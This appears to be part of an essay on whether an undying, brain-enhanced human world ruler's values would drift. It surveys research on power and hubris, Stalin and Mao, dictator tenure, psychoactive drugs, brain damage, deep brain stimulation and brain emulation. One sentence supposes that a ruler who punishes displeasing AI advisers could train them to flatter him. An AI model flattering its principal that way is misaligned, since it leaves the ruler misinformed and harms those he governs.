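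Researchers can sometimes separate change from selection by studying very close elections, in which luck more or less decides who takes office. In *Effect of Holding Office on the Behavior of Politicians* (2016), Daniel Enemark and colleagues had Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost play games that measured how readily they returned favours. The winners returned favours more readily, so holding office seems to have changed their behaviour, in a way that could help either a trustworthy partner or a corrupt one. These local politicians had voters and colleagues to satisfy, which gave them reasons to return favours that a world ruler would not have.

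Suppose the president starts torturing prisoners in year 5. If power changed him, people who preferred a human ruler were right about his original values, which then got worse. This raises *p*, the probability that a ruler's values end up as bad as a misaligned AI's. If he already had these values, and power revealed them or they helped him gain power, those people misjudged him from the start. This lowers *H*, the worth of human rule before any drift. Freezing his values in year 0 would help only if power changed him.

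### Hubris syndrome

The boldest claim about how power changes people is that it can cause a personality disorder. David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed this in 2009. *Hubris Syndrome: An Acquired Personality Disorder?* lists 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice, equating the nation's interests with one's own, and certainty that God or history will vindicate one's decisions. Leaders have the syndrome if they show at least three symptoms, including at least one of the five that do not belong to any recognised personality disorder. Owen and Davidson reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and diagnosed the syndrome in David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. They believed that it develops over years of success with few constraints, and usually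 fades when the leader loses power.

Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and other records rather than clinical examinations, and they knew how each leader's biggest decisions had turned out. A prime minister who ignores advice may look decisive after winning a war but hubristic after losing one. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher and a public critic of Blair. Most of the symptoms concern overconfidence and manner, so a leader could develop them all and still keep the goals he had when he took office. If the syndrome does fade after a leader resigns, it may be a reaction to the circumstances of office, which would not end for a ruler who never left.

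Peter Garrard, Owen and colleagues later looked for the syndrome in language by comparing transcripts of Thatcher and Blair with those of John Major, who had not received the diagnosis (*Linguistic Biomarkers of Hubris Syndrome*, 2014). Blair said "I", "me" and "sure" more often the longer he was in office. Thatcher's and Blair's language also became more complex, measured by how unpredictable their words were, during periods when they seemed hubristic. But Thatcher and Blair favoured "we" over "I" more than Major did throughout their time in office. Because this difference was there from the beginning, years of power can't have caused it. With only three speakers, it is also hard to separate a syndrome from personal style.

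### Years in office and age

In *The Dictator Effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that the longer dictators stay in power, the more they reduce economic growth, raise inflation and weaken institutions, especially in the young states of Africa and the Near East. Power may slowly corrupt them, but a dictator may also do more harm because he runs out of ideas, collects flatterers or needs to pay off more and more supporters, none of which requires a change in what he wants.

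*No Country for Old Men*, by the economists Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau, presents a model in which a dictator's behavior can change while his values stay the same. The dictator in the model spreads the country's resources over the years he expects to rule. If age or political danger shortens that time, he takes more now and the economy grows more slowly. The economists tested this on dictators in 116 countries, partly by comparing each dictator with himself at different ages, and the results supported the model.

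A simple version shows why. Suppose that wealth the president leaves in the economy grows by 5% a year, that he cares only about what he can spend himself, and that he has a probability *h* of dying or losing power within the year. A dollar he leaves for a year is then worth

1.05(1 − *h*)

dollars to him. He gains by leaving it only while *h* is below about 4.8%. A man of 60 has roughly a 1% chance of dying within a year, so if he has few enemies he invests. At 85 the chance is around 10%, and he takes what he can. If he stops ageing and no one can overthrow him, *h* stays close to zero and he goes on investing for centuries. So the bad economic record of old dictators may say very little about an undying one, who might look after his country as a farmer looks after land he expects to keep.

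Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam studied international disputes between 1875 and 2002 in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (2005). Older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. The pattern varied by type of regime, though, and seems to have reversed where one man ruled without institutions to check him, the type closest to the president's.

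Many rulers are already old. Hatfield, Hernandez Ramones and colleagues (2026), in *As Trump turns 80, who are the oldest*, found that the median age of national leaders was 63 and that only 16 of 186 were older than Donald Trump, who was turning 80. According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average dictator was 55 in 1950 and is now 65, while the average democratic leader has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and methods of keeping power, and links it to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. If dictators do rule worse as they age, anti-ageing treatment might remove some of the causes, such as failing health and having few years left to live, but it would not remove the effects of a very long time in power.

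### Stalin and Mao

Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong each led a huge country for about a generation, and historians know a lot about what they did. Both committed their worst crimes well before the end of their rule, which suggests that long rule did not steadily corrupt them. Stalin became the Communist Party's general secretary in 1922 and died in 1953. The famine that followed his seizure of the peasants' land and grain killed at least five million people in 1932 and 1933, and his police shot about 680,000 in 1937 and 1938. He went on imprisoning and killing people until he died, but never again ordered so many executions in so short a time. As Caplan notes, Mao became the worst mass murderer in history only twelve years into a reign of nearly thirty. The famine caused by his Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China quickly, killed perhaps 30 million people.

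Both men had also killed readily at the start. In 1918, while collecting grain in Tsaritsyn, Stalin ordered suspected plotters shot on little or no evidence. In the first years of Communist rule, Mao proposed execution quotas of about one person per thousand, and by his own later account the campaign killed 700,000. Mao's politics had once been very different. In 1920 he called for his home province of Hunan to become an independent republic. He abandoned that position nearly thirty years before he ruled China, so power over the country can't have caused the change.

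Bad information explains part of what happened later. In 1958, Chinese officials who were afraid to disappoint Mao claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was around 200 million. The state then took grain that the peasants needed to eat. Mao still wanted a strong communist China, but he believed there was more food than there was. In the Soviet Union, the 1937 census found millions fewer people than Stalin had publicly claimed. He suppressed it and had its organisers arrested, which taught other officials that reporting bad news was dangerous.

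A ruler's own violence can make this worse. The more enemies he makes, the more he has to lose if he falls, so he promotes people for loyalty rather than ability and gets poorer advice. An observer might see his decisions grow wilder and conclude that he had changed, although he was pursuing the same aims with less idea of what was going on. Honest AI advisers would prevent much of this. But if he punishes and replaces systems that displease him, he could train them to flatter him as thoroughly as Mao's officials did.

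Fear explains other late decisions. By the summer of 1959 Mao had begun to moderate the Great Leap Forward. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised it in a letter, Mao treated this as an attack on his leadership. He purged Peng and returned to the extreme policies while the famine spread. When he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, aged 72, he feared that a successor would denounce him as Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. This second fear came from knowing that he would die, and an immortal Mao would not have had to worry about what his successors said.

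A ruler who fears a coup has a reason to kill generals and ministers whatever his other aims are, but he gains no safety by starving peasants. Caplan (2008) argues in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also counts fanatical belief among the main causes of the atrocities under Stalin and Mao. On this view, Stalin and Mao did such harm because they held on to certain values for so long.

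Illness affected both men. Stalin had serious circulatory disease in his last years. In 1952 his doctor, Vladimir Vinogradov, advised him to rest, and Stalin later had him arrested. The post-mortem found badly hardened arteries in Stalin's brain, and Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors at his deathbed, suspected that the disease had made him more distrustful and worsened his judgment. Mao developed a disease of the motor nerves and by the end could hardly speak. Most of Mao's worst decisions came before this illness, so it can't explain them.

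The biographer Stephen Kotkin makes a stronger case that power changed Stalin. He thinks that building and running a dictatorship produced many of the traits that other writers trace to Stalin's childhood, such as his suspicion and his sense that he was under siege. Kotkin also stresses that Stalin talked like a convinced communist in private, much as he did in public. These claims could both be true if ruling made Stalin more suspicious and vindictive without changing his political aims. Even at their worst, Stalin and Mao wanted security, glory, revenge and a transformed society, which are all familiar human aims. Their records therefore give little support to the idea that thirty years of absolute power makes a person's values alien, though they can't rule out that three hundred years would.

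### Succession and Sandberg's estimate

Soviet and Chinese policy changed quickly after Stalin and Mao died. Within about a month of Stalin's death, his successors had announced an amnesty for over a million prisoners and dropped the case against Vinogradov and other doctors. Mao's successors arrested his widow and her closest allies within a month of his death. In Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that the best thing about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last long. He thought a regime must manage succession well to survive, but that any regime with freer, richer neighbours has to let possible successors learn about them, which weakens the successors' faith. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. An undying president of the whole world would combine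 these two dangers.

So the communist states changed direction largely because one man replaced another, and most of their leaders might have kept the same values. Khrushchev, who had helped run Stalin's purges, and Deng Xiaoping, who had helped run Mao's, are partial exceptions because both later undid much of what they had supported. Caplan wonders whether Deng lost his revolutionary faith when Red Guards, Mao's young militants, crippled his son. Nobody would be able to change the president's mind in this way.

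A ruler's death doesn't reliably bring reform. *When Dictators Die*, by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, argues that death in office, unlike most other changes of leader, rarely gives a country a chance to change its regime. The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, and only their policies changed. Those policies also depended on who won the succession. Torigian (2023), in *A Hard Act to Follow*, disputes the usual account of how Khrushchev and Deng rose. In his book *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, he argues that personal standing and control of the security forces mattered more than offering better policies. If so, succession is something like drawing a new ruler from a group of senior officials. The new ruler is often better than a tyrant, because few of those officials are as extreme as he was.

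Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks immortality would keep most dictators in power for only a little longer. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described fitting a Cox model to databases of political leaders. The model estimates how much a factor such as age changes the chance of losing power at any given time. When he removed the effect of ageing, the average dictator's estimated time in power rose by about four years, from roughly twelve. A new dictator's risk of losing power is high at first because he faces many enemies. It drops as he gets rid of them, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die at home in bed, and that most are brought down by the dangerous people around them.

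Caplan had told the same podcast that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia. That implies a risk of losing power of about 1 in 290 each year from 1953 to 2018. If his yearly risk had instead been constant at the level of a dictator who lasts 16 years on average, his chance of still being in power in 2018 would have been about 2%. But Stalin was not an average dictator, because by 1953 he had killed most of the people who might have replaced him.

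A commenter on *Against immortality* made the same objection more generally, arguing that the average matters less than the few dictators who might stay in power for ever. If about 2% of dictators could keep firm control for a thousand years or more, the commenter argued, the existing data would be too sparse to show it. The last column of the table illustrates this case, with 2% of dictators lasting 1,000 years on average and the rest 16. The table assumes a constant risk of losing power within each group.

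| Years since taking power | Still ruling, average of 12 years | Still ruling, average of 16 years | Still ruling, 2% with an iron grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 500 | practically none | practically none | 1.2% |

In the last column, the 2% make up about nine in ten of the dictators still ruling after a century and account for more than half of all the years dictators spend in power. A commenter on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024) likewise thought that dictators and democratic leaders differ more in how widely their terms vary than in how long they last on average.

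Sandberg's estimate also assumes that the dictator still faces plotters, but the president's loyal machines would protect him from them. Removing old age alone gives a dictator four more years, but removing the plotters as well could give him centuries. Caplan and Sandberg therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Sandberg's figure describes what medicine would do for an ordinary dictator, while Caplan is worried about one who has also removed the other threats to his rule.

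Past rulers are therefore an odd sample for the argument about drift. Almost all of them lost power long before any change in their values could add up over centuries, and the president would be one of the rare exceptions.

### Xi and Putin on long life

Some present rulers are interested in living much longer. On 3 September 2025, before a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, discussing longevity. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025), Putin's interpreter said that people could have organ after organ transplanted, grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. AFP's *Open mic caught Xi, Putin discussing immortality* (2025) adds that Xi's translator quoted a line from a Tang dynasty poem about how few people used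 to reach 70. Putin later said at a press conference that modern treatments, including transplants, gave people reason for hope.

The Russian state also funds research into ageing. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) reported that one of the larger grants, worth up to €308,000, went to Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist widely reported to be Putin's daughter. That would pay for a small laboratory project, but a serious attempt to stop ageing would cost far more. Rulers wanted life extension long before they had any prospect of getting it. Wiblin and Harris mention that Stalin, who died at 74, had his own life-extension programme.

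Transplants are unlikely to make anyone immortal. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body, so repeated liver transplants would not help much. Scientists who spoke to Pattillo (2025) for *National Geographic* also doubted that replacing organs could let people live for ever. Surgeons might one day replace a ruler's heart, kidneys and lungs, but they could not replace his brain and still have the same ruler. He would have to keep his brain working with drugs, repairs or additions, any of which might change what he wants.

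## Clinical evidence that altering the brain alters values

Doctors change people's brains with drugs and electrodes, and they treat patients whose brains have been changed by injury or disease. Nobody has raised a person's mental abilities far above the human range, so these patients are the closest evidence of what enhancement would do to a ruler's values. Randomised trials are the most reliable evidence because they assign people by chance to a drug or a placebo, which means a difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. Surveys and case reports describe more dramatic changes, but they leave more room for other explanations.

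### Antidepressants and other people's pain

Depression makes people anxious and withdrawn, so patients who recover may seem to have a new personality when they have only lost their symptoms. In *Personality change during depression treatment* (2009), Tang and colleagues tried to distinguish personality change from recovery. They gave 120 depressed adults paroxetine, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin. Another 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. Among patients whose depression had improved equally, those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel bad) as those on placebo, and 3.5 times as much change in extraversion. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness*, patients who switched from placebo to paroxetine after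 eight weeks changed much more after the switch than before it.

People who aren't depressed may respond differently. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, gave a similar antidepressant or a placebo for four weeks to 80 healthy people who had a parent or sibling with depression. The drug had no significant effect on neuroticism. Agreeableness rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with placebo, but this result was not significant after the usual correction for testing several traits.

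Both trials measured traits, not values, and a president who worried less might just pursue the same aims more calmly.

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring a value. Healthy volunteers made 172 choices between more money for themselves and fewer painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. A computer then carried out one of the choices. Before starting, 89 volunteers took a single dose of either a placebo or citalopram, which is another serotonin drug. Those on placebo acted as if each shock to the stranger cost them 44p and each shock to themselves cost 35p. On citalopram, the figures were 73p and 60p. An offer of 55p a shock would therefore have persuaded the average person on placebo to hurt the stranger, but not the average person on citalopram.

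In a second group of 86 volunteers, some took levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. They no longer clearly put the stranger's pain above their own, and they chose about ten more shocks for the stranger over the whole experiment than people on placebo did. This effect was weaker than citalopram's.

A single pill raised the price volunteers put on a stranger's pain by about two thirds. It raised the price they put on their own pain just as much, which suggests a general dislike of causing harm more than new concern for other people. The researchers timed the choices for when the drug would be strongest, and a single dose can't show what years of use would do.

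Crockett's earlier trial, *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, found that citalopram made people more likely to say that killing one innocent person to save five is forbidden. The effect appeared only when the harm was emotionally vivid, and it was stronger in people with more empathy. The drug might therefore benefit people with less empathy less, and a ruler who signs orders for distant deaths seldom faces the vivid cases.

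### Psychedelics and beliefs about reality

The best-known study of psychedelics and personality, by Katherine MacLean and colleagues, covered 52 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that the participants had up to four sessions with different doses of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. Their scores for openness to experience, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, rose within two months and were still higher after 14 months.

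Later results have been mixed. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* points out that MacLean's result came from pooling two trials with different dosing, and that the original trial alone showed no significant increase. A later placebo-controlled trial by the same group found higher conscientiousness a month after psilocybin but no significant change in openness. Expectations may also have influenced the early volunteers. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* reports that all participants in one psilocybin trial already took part in religious or spiritual activities, and that staff told them beforehand that the session could increase their insight.

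Recovery from depression may explain some of the increases in patients' openness. *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* compared psilocybin with an ordinary antidepressant. After six weeks, openness had risen by 0.23 in the psilocybin group and 0.28 in the antidepressant group.

Psychedelics may also change what people believe about the world. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, followed people online before and after they took a psychedelic, and checked the results against a clinical trial. People moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. These shifts lasted at least six months. But the online study had no control group, and people who sign up for a psychedelic ceremony may already be looking for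 a new outlook. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* contrasts these findings with a more recent study by Nayak and colleagues, who followed people over time and found little or no change in these beliefs.

A change in a ruler's metaphysical beliefs can change how he acts on his values without changing the values themselves. If the president wants to protect every mind in his country and becomes convinced that rivers have minds, he may start moving towns to protect rivers. His year-0 self would share his wish to protect every mind but might blame the conclusion about rivers on the drug.

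### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which affects movement and the brain's response to rewards. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Some patients who had never gambled much then lose their savings in casinos. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking an agonist, 17.1% had a problem with gambling, buying, sex or binge eating, compared with 6.9% of those who weren't.

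*The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey with a longer list of behaviours, found that about 45% of patients had at least one, including compulsive shopping (15.1%) and hypersexuality (11.7%). Every behaviour was more common in people taking dopamine agonists than in people who had never taken them. Estimates depend heavily on how researchers define a problem and find patients. *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from 2.6% to 34.8%.

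Patients in these surveys were not assigned the drugs at random. Doctors may prescribe agonists more often to certain kinds of patient, and the European survey also found some of the behaviours more often in patients with depression or anxiety. But the drugs are a likely cause because they act directly on the brain's reward system.

These patients may have acquired a new value or lost some of their ability to resist an old temptation. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Gatto and Aldinio, 2019) describes the key symptom as a failure to resist an impulse, which fits the second explanation. A man who gambles every night and regrets it the next morning still seems to value his savings. But the usual criteria for pathological gambling include lying to others about it. If he lies to his wife so that she won't stop him, he is protecting the new desire much as a goal-preserving agent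 protects its goals.

Which explanation was right would make little difference to the people a president rules. If a drug made him want to place large bets, he could risk the army or the treasury, and a bank couldn't stop him by refusing credit.

### Frontal damage and moral judgment

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, helps produce emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) compared six people who had suffered damage to this region on both sides of the brain as adults with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. All six had lost much of their empathy and embarrassment, and five also had a severely reduced sense of guilt. The IQs of the six ranged from 84 to 143.

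Everyone read 50 short scenarios. The six patients gave ordinary answers to most of them, including moral dilemmas in which the harm was indirect. But on 13 hard cases, such as whether to smother one's own baby to save a number of other people, their odds of approving of the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If a healthy person had a 50% chance of approving in such a case, a patient would have a chance of about 82%.

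Because the study had only six patients, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several later studies that found the same pattern in people with frontal injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, can have the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with such damage approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did.

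Answers to imaginary dilemmas may not predict behaviour. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with the same frontal damage rejected unfair offers of real money unusually often, although accepting would have left them better off. Koenigs and colleagues think the damage weakens concern for others but also makes people quick to anger when frustrated. A ruler with both tendencies would be dangerous, but neither an IQ test nor a written ethics test would reveal the danger, because these patients still know the moral rules.

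The patients' values had changed without becoming alien. All six still rejected all the easier cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The drugs, too, seem mostly to have strengthened or weakened common wishes, such as wanting to win money or to avoid hurting someone. This counts against the idea that any large change to the brain produces bizarre goals. It is weaker evidence about a ruler who makes hundreds of changes, or who adds brain tissue or electronics that no human has ever had.

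### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is closer to the implants that a ruler might use. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, a device in the chest sends a weak current through them, and a remote control changes the settings. Doctors use the treatment mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and experimentally for some psychiatric conditions. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions Parkinson's patients who became hypersexual and others who became apathetic. *Losing Meaning* reports that some patients have complained of feeling alienated or like a robot.

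In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had built a large debate on very little first-hand evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agreed that claims should match the evidence, but doubted that the trials Gilbert wanted could show whether stimulation changes people directly. A man whose tremor disappears may go out more, drink more and quarrel with the wife who used to nurse him, even if the stimulation has not changed his personality. Surgeons often reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which could also change behaviour.

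Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, reviewed the research and called the lack of randomised trials a general weakness. The disagreement is also partly about what "personality" means. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, says that scholars still have no single accepted definition.

Case reports can be more convincing when a change comes and goes with electrical stimulation of the brain. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a 60-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who suddenly developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after doctors began stimulating his brain's reward system. When the implant's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Taste in music is a small thing, but he wanted that music for its own sake, and the implant seems to have caused him to want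 it.

An implant also gives other people a way to change a ruler's values. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* is about newer devices, which adjust their own settings in response to brain activity. It quotes a researcher who worried that somebody could manipulate a patient's personality, either accidentally or maliciously. Someone who gained access to the president's implant might be able to change his policies without using force.

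### Intelligence and political attitudes

A ruler would probably want enhancement to make him more intelligent, and intelligence might affect what people value. Intelligent people tend to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, but they also tend to come from different homes than less intelligent people, which might explain the difference. To account for this, *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) compared siblings in more than 300 Minnesota families, many with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions on politics at about 32.

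A child whose IQ was one standard deviation (about 15 points) higher than a sibling's scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on authoritarianism and 0.28 higher on social liberalism. A drop of 0.35 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 36th percentile on authoritarianism. The results were similar after the researchers controlled for education and income, so those probably don't explain all of the effect.

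The study also used genetic scores, which add up many small DNA differences that predict performance on intelligence tests. Children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so a child's score is effectively random once researchers allow for the parents' scores. These estimates pointed in the same direction and were larger, but Edwards and colleagues think they are probably too large, because the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a realistic effect on its overall measure of political views. Genetic scores are also weak predictors. *Sibling validation of polygenic risk scores and complex trait prediction* found a correlation of only 0.165 between predicted and actual differences in siblings' reasoning ability. The same genes might also influence politics by routes other than intelligence, for instance by making people more open to new experiences.

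There is no good reason to extrapolate this result to a president who raises his IQ by 150 points. Doing so would imply that his authoritarianism would fall by 3.5 standard deviations, making him less authoritarian than all but about one person in 4,000. IQ scores show how someone ranks among other people, so a score far above everyone else's has no clear meaning. The more intelligent siblings had also been more intelligent since childhood, while they were forming their opinions, whereas the president would be over sixty and already hold firm opinions before his first upgrade.

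The direction of the effect may also depend on time and place. Earlier studies found that intelligent people were slightly more conservative about economics, but in Minnesota they were less conservative. Edwards and colleagues speculate that intelligent people who moved left for social reasons then adopted the economic views of their new allies. They also suggest that intelligence may help people identify and support prestigious beliefs. In a world dictatorship, the prestigious beliefs would be the dictator's own, so enhancing his intelligence might only make him better at defending them. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* (2026) similarly finds that the link between genes and attitudes to risk and delay varies with childhood environment.

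The authoritarianism scale is also a poor fit for a ruler. Respondents say, for example, whether they agree that children should learn obedience and respect for authority above all. A president may disagree only because he thinks he should obey nobody, rather than because he wants more freedom for everyone, as an ordinary person might.

### Who notices the change

People don't always feel different when a drug changes how they treat others. Crockett and colleagues asked volunteers to rate their feelings on 16 scales. After correcting for the number of scales, they found no statistically reliable differences between citalopram and placebo, although the drug had greatly changed how much money volunteers would accept to hurt someone. A president taking such a drug might sign more or fewer death warrants and think he was only responding to the facts of each case.

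Other people often notice a change in someone's values before that person does. A psychologist used interviews and reports from spouses and other relatives to judge how much empathy and guilt the six frontal patients had lost. *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca* likewise planned to collect ratings from people who knew the 256 participants as well as from the participants themselves. Brain stimulation researchers have described how hard it is to help patients who don't understand or won't acknowledge that their mental state is harming them.

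Patients welcome some changes. Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder is meant to free people from thoughts they don't want. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that what looks like a new personality may be part of recovery, because patients can at last act on their own wishes. If a patient before treatment wanted this change and would have approved of the result, it is not value drift.

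A patient may also accept a change he dislikes in return for something else. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation made him manic and unable to make his own decisions, but without it he was clear-headed and bedridden. While the stimulation was off, he chose, knowing its effects, to have it switched on again and to live in a psychiatric hospital. A ruler might make a similar bargain over an upgrade, trading some of his judgment for ability.

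Stopping treatment reverses some changes but not others. In the European survey, most compulsive behaviours were more common in patients taking dopamine agonists than in patients who had stopped. This suggests that the compulsions often fade, although the survey didn't follow the same patients before and after they stopped. Stimulation can be switched off. Dead frontal tissue does not grow back, and people have reported changes in outlook months after taking psilocybin, even though the drug leaves the body within a day or so.

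Even a reversible change lasts if nobody reverses it. If a Parkinson's patient's medication leads him to empty his bank account, his wife can see the statements and his doctor can lower the dose. An absolute ruler's wife and doctor would have to tell him that he was no longer himself, and they might remember that Stalin arrested the doctor who advised him to rest. Speaking up would be even more dangerous if the treatment had also weakened the ruler's guilt or made him quicker to anger.

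A ruler could arrange a test for such changes while he still wanted to know about them. His doctors could alternate a drug with a placebo each month without telling him which he was taking, and a clerk could count the death sentences he signed in each period. This would detect a change that he couldn't feel. It would help only if someone dared to show him the results and he still thought that signing more death sentences was worse.

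## Brain emulation research and what copying a ruler would change

A ruler who uploads himself keeps his values only if the copy includes whatever in his brain produced them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, suggest that engineers could copy a mind without understanding it. The engineers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. A computer would then apply those rules over and over. The copy would keep the ruler's values even if nobody had ever located them in his brain.

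Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes inside the brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or say that it had none. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a president's speeches might fool a television audience, but it would be guessing what he wanted whenever something new happened.

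### From a brain to a program

Technicians would first preserve the president's brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. This would produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Programmers would then add rules for how each neuron and connection behaves and run the model, ideally in a simulated body and environment. Slicing destroys the brain, so no one could go back to the original if they found an error. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) mentions a slower route, in which artificial parts replace the brain bit by bit.

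Of the steps toward brain emulation, preservation has gone furthest. In 2018 researchers won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's whole brain well enough that others could trace its connections. Nobody has mapped a brain nearly that large. The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts between neurons, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Making the map took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A 2026 map of a male fly also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. This map has roughly 166,700 neurons, few enough that *FPGAFly* (2026) ran them on one chip.

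In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The project's scientists had already recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare the wiring with the cells' activity. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare. They report that no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A human brain has over a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

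The cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and $100 for recent zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that new methods could map a mouse's 70 million neurons in about five years for $100 million, or $1.43 a neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion, which a world ruler could easily pay, though the actual cost could be higher because human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The essay's author expects the first human brain to run on a computer within a few decades.

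Computers can already run very large brain models, but these models don't copy any individual's brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders used general databases of mouse cells and connections, not a scan of one mouse. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron about a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed.

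### Flies in a virtual body

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards a piece of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected published models of the fly's brain and body. Every 15 milliseconds, their program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into commands such as walking forward or grooming. Software already trained to imitate flies then moved the legs.

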